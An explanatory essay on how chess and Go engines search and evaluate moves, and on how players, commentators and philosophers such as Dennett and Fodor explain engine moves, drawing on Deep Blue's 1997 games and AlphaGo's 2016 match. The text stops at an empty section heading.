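# How people explain the moves of chess and Go engines, and what they have learned from them

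## How engines choose moves

A chess or Go engine is a program that takes a position and chooses a move. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go professionals of the time. Engines' lead over people has grown since then. Stockfish, a free chess engine, has long led computer tournaments. Its developers write that they can hardly place it on the human rating scale any more, because a person would have to play it until they had at least a handful of draws and wins.

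Chess and Go engines output moves without explanations. Players, commentators and, more recently, other programs explain the moves afterwards in terms of plans, weaknesses and territory. Professionals in both games also study the moves, hoping to learn from them. How accurate the explanations can be depends on what an engine computes before it moves.

### The two games

Two players play chess on a board of 64 squares, starting with sixteen pieces each. A player wins by checkmate, which means attacking the enemy king so that no legal move saves it. Many games end in a draw. Checkmate is usually many moves away, so players judge a position by features that tend to lead to it. The simplest is material, the pieces each side still has. As a rule of thumb, a knight or a bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. King safety often outweighs material. A king behind a row of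 its own pawns is hard to attack, and a player may sacrifice a piece to break up those pawns. Players also consider how freely the pieces can move and the pawn structure. Pawns cannot move backwards, so a weakness in the structure may last all game. Chess programmers count in plies, where a ply is one move by one player.

Go has simpler rules. Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group removes the whole group from the board. A group that has two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes, is safe from capture because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is dead, even while its stones remain on the board.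 When two neighbouring enemy groups both lack two eyes, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and a single liberty can decide which group is captured.

At the end of the game, each player scores a point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White typically gets 7.5 more points to compensate for moving second. The surrounded area is called territory. Early in the game, territory is mostly potential, so players also speak of influence, the effect that a strong wall of stones has on the open board in front of it. The corners are the easiest to enclose because two edges of the board already form part of the boundary. Centuries of play have produced joseki, standard corner sequences that players regard as balanced for both sides.

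### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

In *Neural Networks for Chess*, Klein (2022) reduces a chess engine to two operations, search and evaluation. Search means examining possible future moves before choosing one. No program can follow every line to the end of the game, so the engine stops at some point and evaluates the position it has reached by giving it a number. By the usual convention, a positive number means the position favours White, and a negative number means it favours Black.

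A tree with two moves for White and two replies to each shows how the engine uses such numbers to choose a move. The figures here are invented and are in hundredths of a pawn.

| White's move | Black's reply | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet knight move | Black castles | +30 |
| Quiet knight move | Black pushes a pawn | +80 |
| Queen takes a pawn | Black traps the queen | −400 |
| Queen takes a pawn | Black overlooks the trap | +150 |

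Black chooses the reply, so White cannot count on getting +150, the largest number in the table. The engine assumes that Black will pick the reply with the lowest number, which gives the knight move a value of +30 and the queen capture a value of −400. It then chooses the knight move for White, which has the higher value. This rule, called minimax, takes the minimum at Black's turns and the maximum at White's, and it works at any depth.

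Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same result while evaluating fewer positions. Suppose the engine has calculated that the knight move guarantees +30. It then turns to the queen capture and first evaluates the reply that traps the queen, at −400. That reply already makes the capture worse than the knight move, so the engine can reject the capture without evaluating the fourth position. The saving depends on luck or good move ordering. If the engine had looked at the queen capture first, it would have had to evaluate all four positions. Real engines therefore try to examine the most promising moves first. Klein wrote a small program of each kind and ran both to a depth of three plies on a position with an immediate checkmate. Plain minimax visited 46,828 positions and alpha-beta visited 9,050.

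Stopping the search at a fixed depth can cut off an exchange of pieces partway through. If the last move searched is a queen capturing a knight, a simple count of the pieces puts that side a knight ahead, even if the opponent can take the queen on the next move. To avoid this error, engines keep searching captures until the position is quiet, and only then evaluate it.

Stockfish also cuts branches that could matter. It drops unpromising moves or searches them less deeply, and it searches important ones, such as checks, more deeply. Its developers calculate that version 15.1, at a depth of 50 plies, considered on average about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 legal moves per ply. At that rate, a tree of that depth holds about 640 million positions; with 30 moves per ply, it would hold about 10<sup>74</sup>. As a result, Stockfish sometimes misses a short checkmate that a plain minimax search would have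 found at a much lower depth. A report that the engine searched to depth 50 also doesn't mean that it examined every line to that depth. If a move is missing from the engine's recommended lines, the engine may have refuted it or may have barely examined it.

Evaluation has changed more than search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version of Stockfish, whose evaluation a chess player could have read. It listed features such as material, pawn structure, king safety and trapped pieces, multiplied each by a weight, and added up the results. The developers of Stockfish removed the last of this hand-written evaluation in version 16.1, and positions are now evaluated by a small neural network, which has no line labelled "king safety". A neural network is a long calculation with many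 adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes on examples until the output is right. This one runs in under a millionth of a second, which allows Stockfish 18 to evaluate more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. For version 19, the developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, with scores from a network of a rival engine, Leela.

The unit of evaluation is still called the centipawn, a hundredth of a pawn, but its meaning has changed. An evaluation of +100 once meant an advantage comparable to one extra pawn. In current versions of Stockfish, it means a 50 per cent chance of winning when Stockfish plays itself under set conditions. A score near zero means that a draw is almost certain. Since the score is a forecast of a result between two engines, it is a mistake to read it as a count of pawns or as one's own chances of winning.

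### Tree search with a policy and a value

The strongest Go engines and the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Lc0 or Leela for short) search differently. This family of engines began with AlphaGo, which learned first from human games and then by playing itself. Its successor AlphaGo Zero used no human games, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, a freely available Go engine of the same family.

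These engines use a larger neural network with two outputs. The policy gives each legal move a probability before any search. The value estimates the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the policy limits the breadth of the search, since the engine spends little time on moves with a low probability. The value limits its depth, since the engine can evaluate a line without playing it out to the end of the game.

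The search is called Monte Carlo tree search, and Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* describes it as a loop. Each round starts from the position on the board and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the engine carries the value back up the path, adding one visit to every move along the way and updating each move's average. The value changes sign at every step because a good result for one player is bad for the other. The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older programs that finished each line with random moves, which AlphaZero and its relatives replace with the network's value.

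At every position on the way down, the engine has to decide which move to follow. It takes the one with the highest score on this formula:

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has evaluated so far beneath the move. P is the move's probability under the policy, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant set by the programmer (Wu used 1.1). The first term favours moves that have turned out well in the search. The second is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high probability under the policy and shrinks as a move gets more visits.

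Take c = 1.5 and a position with N = 100 visits, divided between two moves.

| Move | P | n | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 90 | 0.10 | 0.082 | 0.182 |
| B | 0.05 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.068 | 0.268 |

The policy gave A ten times the probability of B, and A has had nine times as many visits. But the few lines the engine has tried after B have gone better, and B wins the comparison, so the next round goes through B. If both averages stayed the same, the next 82 rounds would go through B before A got another turn. In practice the averages change. The search may find a refutation of B on the eleventh visit, and then the engine returns to A.

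AlphaZero and Leela use a different rule to choose which move to play: they pick the one with the most visits. If the search stopped at the point shown in the table, the engine would play A, which has 90 visits to B's 10, although B has twice the average value. This is sensible because an average over ten positions is unreliable. It also means that the recommended move depends on when the search stops. After those 82 further rounds, B would lead by 92 visits to 90.

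During training, the engine plays games against itself, choosing each move by search. The training procedure then adjusts the network so that its policy comes closer to the visit counts and its value comes closer to the actual result of the game. Silver and colleagues write the error to be reduced as (z − v)² − π · log p, plus a term that keeps the network's numbers small. Here z is the result, v the value, π the share of visits each move received and p the policy. A move like B, which the policy rated too low but the search visited often, gets a higher probability the next time. Because too low a probability can also keep the search from exploring a good move enough, the engine mixes random noise into the policy at the root of the tree during training. In KataGo, a quarter of the root policy is noise. AlphaZero's chess network trained on 44 million such games, with 800 rounds of search per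 move. The only chess knowledge it started with was the rules, so no human concept entered the training as a label or a goal.

The two kinds of search differ in how they handle mistakes in the evaluation. Minimax passes a single number up the tree, so one badly misjudged position can determine the value of the whole line. Monte Carlo tree search averages over all the positions beneath a move, and Silver and colleagues suggest that errors in opposite directions then tend to cancel. In their 100-game chess match in 2017, AlphaZero did not lose a game to Stockfish, which still used a hand-written evaluation, though AlphaZero examined 80 thousand positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. Alpha-beta search now leads again in chess, using a neural evaluation, and Monte Carlo tree search still leads in Go.

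### What an engine shows its user

For any position, an engine reports an evaluation and a principal variation, which is the sequence of moves it expects if both sides play their best. lucidar.me's *How to use Stockfish in command line* shows raw output from Stockfish at depth 1, with a score of 2 centipawns and a principal variation of one move, the knight from g1 to f3. On request, an engine also lists alternative moves, each with its own score and continuation, though in Stockfish this takes computing time away from the search for the best move and slightly weakens the result.

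Go programs show more. PyPI's *Go/Baduk/Weiqi playing and teaching app with a variety of AIs* describes a KataGo-based teaching program that colours candidate moves by how many points each is likely to lose. It can also display the raw policy and shade every intersection by its expected owner. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo predicts ownership to speed up training and does not use the predictions in actual play. Wu argues that they help because a win or loss alone does not show the network which part of the board went wrong, whereas an ownership map does. The map looks much like an explanation because Go players talk in terms of territory, but it cannot show that KataGo moved in order to take a shaded corner.

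The principal variation also needs care, because its relation to the score depends on the type of search. In a minimax search, the score is the evaluation at the end of that line, so a reader can play through the moves to see where it came from. In a Monte Carlo tree search, the score is an average over thousands of positions, most of them outside the displayed line. The policy is only a starting point for the search, though Leela can also play from it with no search at all. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), a Leela network played this way on the chess server Lichess and earned ratings between about 2,100 and 2,300. That is the level of a strong amateur, so a large part of the engine's strength comes from the search.

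No engine gives reasons for its moves. Stockfish's developers point out that it does not even label moves as blunders or brilliancies; websites add those labels based on its numbers. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, make the more general point that an evaluation shows which move the engine ranks higher but not the chess ideas behind the ranking. In principle, one could print every position the engine searched, with its score, and the list would contain the full cause of the move. But ten seconds of Stockfish on the best hardware would produce some five billion positions. No one could read them all, and doing so would still not teach a player what to do in the next game.

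### Plausible, faithful and predictive explanations

An explanation of an engine's move is plausible if it convinces a knowledgeable listener, and faithful if it names what actually made the engine choose the move. People easily mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one, as happened in the 1997 match between Kasparov and Deep Blue. Late in the first game, Deep Blue made a puzzling rook move that Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped to build the machine, later wrote came from a bug in the program. As Klein retells it, Kasparov and his team analysed why Deep Blue had chosen this move over a more natural one with the same rook, and concluded that it must have calculated a checkmate twenty or more moves ahead. They were among the best chess experts, and their inference was reasonable because Deep Blue was famous for deep calculation.

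Hsu's explanation is faithful, but it is useless to anyone who wants to play chess better. For that purpose an explanation has to be predictive, meaning that a player can use it to judge correctly what is good in positions they have not seen before. Press and Golubev test explanations in this way, and state that they do not measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. In their example of an explanation that fails, "Black has a pawn on d6" is true after the best move in a certain position and false after the second-best, but it stays true when a later mistake throws the advantage away. "The player to move is ahead in material" does much better. In their collection it holds in 61.5 per cent of the positions that Stockfish scores as clearly good for that player and in 5.5 per cent of those it scores as clearly bad. A beginner can use that rule whether or not Stockfish's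 network does anything like counting the pieces.

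## How players and commentators build stories about engine moves

Deep Blue's last move in the first game of the 1997 match was the puzzling rook move that Kasparov's team reportedly took as a sign of very deep calculation. Kasparov, playing White, had two connected pawns close to promotion. According to the game score in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, Deep Blue moved its rook from d5 to d1, Kasparov pushed a pawn to within one square of becoming a queen, and Deep Blue resigned.

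### The rook move in game 1

Murray Campbell, another of Deep Blue's designers, also blamed a bug for the move, as Hsu did. In an interview carried by UALR Public Radio (2014), he said that because of the bug the program "had played a random move".

Popular retellings also confuse the rook move with a move from the next game. Finley (2012) doesn't say which of the first two games the move came from, and calls it a sacrifice. He also applies to it a remark by the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who admired a refined move "of defending while ahead". Seirawan was talking about game 2, since Deep Blue was losing when it made the rook move. Readers of Finley's version will wrongly conclude that a bug produced the move everyone admired.

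The other addition is the claim that the bug cost Kasparov the match. Campbell thinks Kasparov overestimated the machine in game 2, but he calls this a theory and says only Kasparov could confirm it. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report by the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat soon after the match, gives the claim little support. It describes Kasparov as exuberant after game 1, says Deep Blue had played exactly as he expected, and does not mention the rook move in its account of the game. The claim that Kasparov's team inferred a distant checkmate also comes from Hsu, who was on the opposing team, and Klein introduces it with "allegedly". The anecdote illustrates well how people explain engine moves, but the evidence for it is weak.

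### The bishop move in game 2

Game 2 is much better documented. Deep Blue had White, and by move 36 Kasparov's pieces were cramped. The obvious plan was to send the queen to b6 and win two pawns, but Black could then push a pawn from e5 to e4, opening lines for his queen and bishop. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns on b5 and then put its bishop on e4, blocking the black pawn. Kasparov resigned eight moves later.

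After game 3 Kasparov told the audience that he knew how computers played and could not understand how this one had found the bishop move. He suggested that people might have been making moves for it. After the match he said instead that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger". Both explanations rest on the premise that a computer always takes material when it can. If that is true, either a human intervened or the computer has become something new. Kasparov had some grounds for the premise. Klein notes that he trained with the chess program Fritz, which had a reputation for grabbing pawns, and the grandmaster John Nunn wrote at the time that Fritz and most other programs went for the material in this position too.

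Schaeffer and Plaat give the programmers' explanation. Deep Blue first preferred the queen move. As it searched deeper, it scored that move lower because Black got too much in return for the pawns. The program then took about 15 minutes by their account, instead of the usual three, and settled on the bishop move. Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who worked with the Deep Blue team, later wrote that its logs list every move it played as the first move of the principal variation immediately beforehand.

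Other engines did not reproduce the choice at once. Campbell said in 2005, in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), that modern computers could replicate practically every move Deep Blue played, given enough time. A few months later Mader (2006), in *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*, tested this claim on the pawn exchange that prepared the bishop move, running Fritz 9 for 21 hours and Deep Shredder 9 for 47. Each engine examined more positions than the roughly 55 billion he estimated for Deep Blue, but both still rated the queen move higher.

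Fritz's score for the queen move fell from 2.00 pawns to 1.04 as the search went deeper. After about forty minutes, the line it expected no longer included taking the second pawn. Instead, the queen went back to f2 and the bishop went to e4.

Albert Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, found that the leading engines of that year chose Deep Blue's pawn exchange. One of them, Komodo 8, also rated the queen move as acceptable, provided that White followed it with the bishop move. White's advantage shrank only if the queen then took the pawn on a6 and let Black's e-pawn advance. Kasparov had been struck by the refusal of a pawn, but on this analysis White needed to stop the e-pawn and could do that in either order.

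Analysts on the internet soon worked out that Kasparov had resigned a position he could probably have drawn by perpetual check, an endless series of checks from which the king cannot escape. Kasparov asked how a machine that found the bishop move could miss such an "easy" draw. Schaeffer and Plaat answer that the consequences of the bishop move lay within the depth Deep Blue could search, while the perpetual check lay a few plies beyond it. Search depth explains both the good move and the bad one, which neither of Kasparov's stories did. Klein reports that Kasparov acknowledged in a later book that he had been wrong and owed the Deep Blue team an apology.

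### AlphaGo's move 37

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. In the second game it had Black, and its move 37 was a shoulder hit, which is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side nearer the centre. Shoulder hits are common, but this one was on the fifth line from the edge. Professionals avoided fifth-line shoulder hits because they let the opponent take a wide strip of territory between the stone and the edge.

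Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost five games to AlphaGo the previous October, also found it strange initially, but he came to see it as beautiful and said he had never seen a human play such a move. In some retellings, Lee was so shaken that he left the room. Minocher (2024), drawing on Philippe Sormani's close study of the broadcast, writes in *The technological drama of AI* that Lee had gone out to smoke before the move, and that other scholars have put the break after it.

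People usually quote a figure of one in 10,000 for move 37. AlphaGo's policy network, which had learned from human games, estimated that a human expert would choose the move that often in that position. About 325 points were empty after 36 moves, so someone placing a stone at random would have chosen this one about thirty times as often. The figure measures how strongly human habit counted against the move, not how good the move was or how likely AlphaGo was to play it once its search had compared the results of different moves.

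Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, also writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win, and he calls this incredible foresight. The stone may well have been useful by then, but any stone that faces the open centre has many chances to become useful as fighting spreads across the board. Its later usefulness is equally compatible with a good general judgement that the centre was worth a stone. To show that AlphaGo foresaw this particular use, one would need to find it in the program's search at move 37.

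### Lee's move 78

Lee lost the first three games. He was behind again in the fourth when he played move 78, wedging a white stone between black stones in the centre. AlphaGo responded badly and its position collapsed. The Chinese champion Gu Li called the move divine, and people still call it that. Lee said afterwards that it was the only move he could find.

DeepMind reported that AlphaGo's value network still gave it about a 70 per cent chance of winning at move 79, and that the estimate fell sharply only around move 87. This gave commentators a story in which a human had seen deeper than the machine. Lee Sedol's wedge at move 78 worked because AlphaGo missed a reply that would have kept it ahead, which stronger engines and professionals working with them later found.

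The wedge was still a reasonable move, because Lee was losing and a losing player should look for moves that are hard to answer. But calling it "divine" implied that the wedge alone turned the game, and commentators had judged that partly from the result.

### From surprise to a natural move

The stories usually begin with a surprising move. People compare it with the moves they would have considered, which Campbell suggests are few. He describes human players as having "censors", which rule out most moves before any calculation. The censors are nearly always right, but they occasionally rule out a good move, and a program without them will find some of these.

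How people react to a surprising move depends on how much they trust the engine. Campbell's colleagues saw many strange moves while testing Deep Blue and tended to assume a bug. After a long investigation, they would find that every other move lost or made the position clearly worse. Kasparov's team is said to have made the opposite mistake, trusting the machine and finding a deep reason for a move caused by a bug. As the programs improved, Campbell says, a strange move was almost always a good one. It is therefore sensible to trust a strong engine's move before understanding it, but that trust does not support any particular explanation of why the move is good.

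Players and commentators arrive at such an account by looking through possible continuations until one makes sense. There are so many continuations that a determined reader will usually find an explanation, and it will usually be an idea good players already have a name for, such as restraining a pawn or building influence. A column in The Independent did this with an earlier plan of Deep Blue's in game 1, suggesting that "perhaps the machine had already seen the idea" of a bishop manoeuvre and two pawn advances that it completed several moves later. The column was right to say "perhaps", because an engine that searches again at every turn can produce a neat sequence without having intended it from the start.

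Go players have openly built their own explanations of engine moves. Minocher read 837 online forum threads and posts about AlphaGo from 2016 to 2020, along with newsletters of the American Go Association. Soon after DeepMind announced the program, one player asked whether such programs would ever explain a move other than by giving win percentages. Professionals supplied explanations in scores of commentaries. Minocher also quotes the Go researchers Attila Egri-Nagy and Antti Törmänen, who wrote in 2020 that the community's next task was to find new narratives for winning plans, "no matter whether these plans are present in the AIs or not". That is a reasonable aim for a teacher, since a student needs a plan that works, but it is misleading to present the plan as the engine's own.

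Once people have a story that explains a move, it no longer looks strange. Campbell says people call such moves beautiful "afterwards in hindsight", though they are very hard to see beforehand. Psychologists call the general effect hindsight bias. In experiments Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about a little-known historical conflict, and some also learned how it had ended. Those who knew the ending rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. A commentator who has seen the engine's move is in the same position when judging whether a strong player would have found it.

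People also invent reasons for their own choices. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position on the table. If people can invent reasons for a choice they made a minute ago, a fluent explanation of an engine's move is weak evidence that the explanation is right.

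Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, who taught at an online Go school where many students secretly used engines, described a related effect in 2026. People asked to judge whether a player had cheated tended to underestimate how likely it was. Vazquez Nuñez thinks this is because they usually check the game with an engine, come to agree with the moves it picks, and conclude that the suspicious move was the natural one to play. This is a teacher's observation, not an experiment, but it fits Fischhoff's result well.

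Hindsight may also have made Deep Blue's bishop move seem more natural. Kasparov said that only the best players in the world could have found it. Eighteen years later, a reader commenting on Silver's article called it "completely natural" for most reasonably strong players. The reader gave a proper reason, that Black's threat to advance the e-pawn looks dangerous and people like to win safely. To tell whether the move is natural or only seems so in hindsight, one would have to show the position to strong players who had never seen the game.

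### How annotators test their explanations

Good annotators test their explanations instead of stopping at the first story that fits. If they think a move prevents something, they can play a different move, let the engine answer for the other side, and see whether the thing happens. If it does, and the score drops, the explanation has passed a test it could have failed. Nunn's notes to game 2 have this form. He says what the bishop move prevents and gives the line in which White takes the pawns and Black gets counterplay. He then asks whether Deep Blue rejected that line through very deep analysis or "some subtle programming", and leaves the question open.

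An engine can also show that the order of moves matters. In game 3 Kasparov retreated a knight to h3 at move 12. In a second article on the match, *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) compared this with developing a bishop to e3 first. Komodo gave White a small advantage after the bishop move (+0.31) and none after the retreat (−0.03). In the continuations, the bishop on e3 lets White capture a black knight that comes to d4. Black then has to recapture with the e-pawn, which frees f4 for White's pieces. After the immediate retreat, Black has time to support the knight with another pawn. An annotator can use this to tell a student why the retreat was slightly early, and the student can check the reason by playing through both lines.

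The same article compares Nunn's criticisms of Deep Blue's play in game 4 with the choices of Komodo, a much stronger engine than any Nunn had in the 1990s.

| Deep Blue's move | Nunn's comment | Komodo 8's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 22. Pawn to a3 | No visible purpose beyond a general precaution | The same move |
| 23. Knight to c3 | Deep Blue seems to be "floundering" | The same move |
| 24. Pawn to b4 | Very ugly; seriously weakens the king | The same move |
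| 26. Pawn to b5 | Inconsistent; White should wait | A knight move, then waiting |

Komodo's analysis supported Nunn's judgment of only the last of the four moves. Nunn wrote that if White were human, one would say he had lost the thread. Nunn's principles were sound in general, and Deep Blue did come close to losing later in the game, but he had attributed to confusion three moves that a stronger engine also chose.

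The logs support his language better in game 3. He wrote that Deep Blue could not find a constructive plan when it moved its king into the corner at move 16. As the program searched deeper, it had switched from a rook move to a pawn move to the king move, with scores that differed by about a tenth of a pawn, so "planless" is a fair description. Komodo did not rank the king move among its top choices, though it rated the position roughly equal.

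The method depends on which alternatives the annotator tries and on the engine used to test them. In 1998 Nunn was convinced that Kasparov had missed a win late in game 4 by not advancing a pawn to d4. Using the best software available, he gave two defences for White, both of which failed. Komodo found a third, a rook move to h6 that holds the draw. Deep Blue's log from the game lists the same rook move as its planned reply to the pawn advance.

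## Whether a strategic story can be faithful to a move chosen by search

An annotator who shows that a bishop move stops a pawn advance, and that the score drops when the pawn gets through, has found out something true about the position. It is a further claim that the engine chose the bishop move for that reason. A short argument concludes that claims of this kind are always wrong:

1. The engine plays a move because its value after search is the highest.
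2. That value combines a very large number of positions.
3. A strategic story names one or two features of the game.
4. So the story does not state the cause of the move.

If the argument works, it disposes of every sentence like "the engine wanted to restrict the king" before anyone has looked at a board.

### How far the argument holds

Engines generally play the move with the highest value, but Leela and AlphaZero play the move with the most visits, which is usually the same one. This exception doesn't make strategic stories more faithful, because a visit count is no closer to a plan than a score is. Either way, the engine chooses by comparing moves, so the reason for its choice must be something that separates that move from the others. A score of +0.90 doesn't explain the choice if three other moves also score +0.90.

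The claim that a move's value combines very many positions fits Monte Carlo tree search, which averages them. In minimax, the value comes from a single position, and the others limit how high or low it can be. If Black's two replies to a knight move lead to +30 and +80, the move is worth +30. Raising the +80 to +200 would not change that, but lowering it to +10 would reduce the move's value to +10. Most positions in a large minimax search could change a good deal in value without affecting the engine's choice, and so could any one position in an average over 10,000. The search uses all these positions, but few of them matter individually, so a list of them would not explain well why the engine moved as it did.

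Stories usually name only one or two features, but sometimes that is enough. If a move forces checkmate, saying so and giving the few lines that prove it fully explains the move. Press and Golubev leave such positions out of their tests because the mating line already explains the move. Older versions of Stockfish also had a hand-written evaluation that, unlike a neural network's, could be broken down by feature. One could take the final positions of two lines and subtract their scores feature by feature. If one line came out 0.40 pawns better and king safety accounted for 0.32 of that (invented figures), saying that the other line "leaves the king less safe" would account for most of the difference the engine calculated. It would not explain why the search arrived at those two positions.

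The weakest step is the conclusion, which follows only if a statement of a cause has to be complete, and we don't normally require that. A shop's takings for a week depend on thousands of customers' decisions, each made for its own reasons, but it may still be true that takings fell because it rained. Similarly, most of the winning lines in a search may share a feature. Suppose a search evaluates 10,000 positions after a pawn advance, the enemy king is shut in the corner in 8,000 of them, and those 8,000 score far better than the rest. The trapped king may well be the reason for the high average, even though no single line establishes that.

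The feature that a strategic story cites may be present without being the reason the engine chose the move. A pawn that shuts in the king might also take a square from a knight, and the effect on the knight might be what matters. Counting lines cannot separate the two effects, because both appear in the same lines. The argument from search therefore shows that a short story is incomplete and that nobody can verify it just by looking at the move. Whether the story is also false depends on the position and the engine.

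### Why this move and not that one

A story has less to cover if the question is narrower. Press and Golubev use contrastive explanations, which look at what becomes true after one move but not after a named alternative. In one of their examples, from a 2019 game between Magnus Carlsen and Viswanathan Anand, Anand pushed a pawn to d4 and Stockfish preferred to push one to c4. The explanation only has to cover how the lines after the two moves differ, and can leave out what they share, which includes most of the board. Press and Golubev compare positions several moves further on, since a move is often good because of what it makes possible later.

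The right explanation of a move depends on the alternative it is compared with. An engine may choose a pawn advance over a rook move because the advance restricts the king, and over an exchange of queens because the exchange would end the attack. Both explanations can be true. If an annotator writes that the engine advanced the pawn "to restrict the king" but doesn't name the alternative, the explanation is incomplete. Deep Blue's bishop move in 1997 is easier to explain than most because everyone compared it with the same alternative, the queen move.

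Explaining why an engine's search ranked one move above another can take a long answer. A lead of 0.40 pawns may be made up of twenty small advantages, each too minor to mention on its own. In that case, a story that picks out one of them is misleading, however natural it sounds. Endgame tablebases raise the same difficulty more sharply, because they contain perfect moves but no evaluation of features.

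### The program that wanted its queen out early

Philosophers were arguing about such descriptions when chess programs were still weak. In *Brainstorms*, Daniel Dennett (1981) reports what the designer of one chess program said about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Players usually avoid this because the opponent gains time by attacking the queen with lesser pieces. The remark predicted the program's behaviour well, since one could count on chasing its queen around the board, yet nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Dennett used the example against Jerry Fodor, who held that believing something requires a sentence-like representation of it in the head.

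In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) described several ways a program could come to behave like this. The left column below lists his mechanisms, and the right column adds what would stop the early queen moves in each case.

| Why the queen comes out early | What would stop it |
|---|---|
| A general rule tells the program to bring out its highest-rated piece, so during the game it sets itself the goal of moving the queen | Rating another piece higher |
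| The program considers cheap pieces first but scores moves by how aggressive they are, and cheap pieces have few aggressive moves in the opening | Rewarding aggression less at the start |
| The program fights for the centre with poor tactics, and good opponents exploit this until only the queen can protect its knights | Opponents who don't exploit it |
| The program executes an instruction to move the queen early, but never stores that instruction as something it can reason about | Deleting the instruction |

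Cummins sets the first case aside as boring because the program does represent the goal. He remarks that in the case of the poor tactics, the goal really belongs to the opponent. The designer's description fits all four programs equally well as long as they play ordinary games against good opponents. It is predictive in every case but explains very little about what makes the queen move. The only way to tell the programs apart is to change something and watch what happens.

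In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor accepted the example but denied that it damaged his theory. He argued that the rules a machine runs by need not be written down in it, and that some cannot be, or the machine would never start. But a thought that helps to cause the next step in a process has to be represented explicitly. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, quotes Fodor's slogan for this: "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". The chess program computes with representations of the board, so it must contain them. It does not compute with the thought about the queen, so on Fodor's view that thought causes nothing. He allowed that people would go on using such descriptions, much as they call river water "water" although it is not pure H<sub>2</sub>O, but he treated them as derivative. Chandler takes him to mean that a description with no corresponding inner state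 cannot explain anything.

By this standard, "the engine advanced the pawn to restrict the king" explains the move only if something inside the engine represents the king's restriction and affects the choice of move. Experiments can test whether a neural network contains such a representation, but finding one would not show that it affected the choice. *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) found only a moderate correlation between how well one can read a concept off a network's activations and how important the concept is to the network's output.

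Dennett had doubted from the start that a useful description must have a matching structure inside the machine. In a review of Fodor's book (Dennett, 1988), he wrote that he had still not seen an argument from the usefulness of such descriptions to Fodor's strong realism. His fullest answer came in *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), which starts from a picture of 900 black and white dots. Sending the picture dot by dot always takes 900 bits. If the dots mostly form stripes, it takes fewer bits to send "ten black, ten white, and so on, with the following exceptions". Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even when there are many exceptions. Two people may find different patterns in the same data, one simple and often wrong, the other complicated and more accurate, and both patterns are real if both people can make money by betting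 on the next dot.

Dennett then applies this to chess. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to one simple rule, and in principle someone could arrange a vast number of them to compute chess moves. An observer who realised this could predict what the cells would do by working out a good chess move, without calculating trillions of cells through many thousands of steps. On Dennett's reading, Fodor would call the pattern real only if it existed in pure form in some hidden process, with noise added on top. Dennett answers that the order may instead be "the statistical effect of very many concrete minutiae". This could almost describe Monte Carlo tree search, where a preference for shutting in kings might exist only as a tendency in the averages.

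However, being shorter than a full list and winning bets show that a description is predictive, and Dennett makes only a modest claim about how much such descriptions predict in chess. He says in a footnote that treating the opponent as a rational player usually rules out only ninety per cent of the legal moves. With 35 legal moves, that leaves three or four, and those are the moves annotators argue about. "This engine likes to restrict kings" could describe a real pattern over a thousand games and still be the wrong explanation for a particular pawn move.

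Chandler suggests a position between the two. A system tacitly wants an outcome if producing that outcome is what its behaviour is for, even if nothing inside it represents the outcome. He applies this to the early queen, which seems a poor fit because, in the case he takes from Cummins, the programmer never intended the early queen moves. The suggestion suits engines trained by self-play better. If shutting in the king tended to win games, and training strengthened the habit because of those wins, the pawn advance can reasonably be said to be for shutting in the king. But this depends on the history of training, which is hard to check.

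Dennett and Fodor agree about how the queen program worked but disagree about which descriptions of it should count as explanations. Without settling this, one can check a story about a single move by asking whether the engine would still have preferred the move if the feature in the story had been missing. The story is faithful about the choice if the engine would then have preferred a different move, though Fodor would still deny that the engine wanted anything. If the engine would have preferred the same move anyway, the story has not identified what made the difference.

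### Testing a story by changing the position

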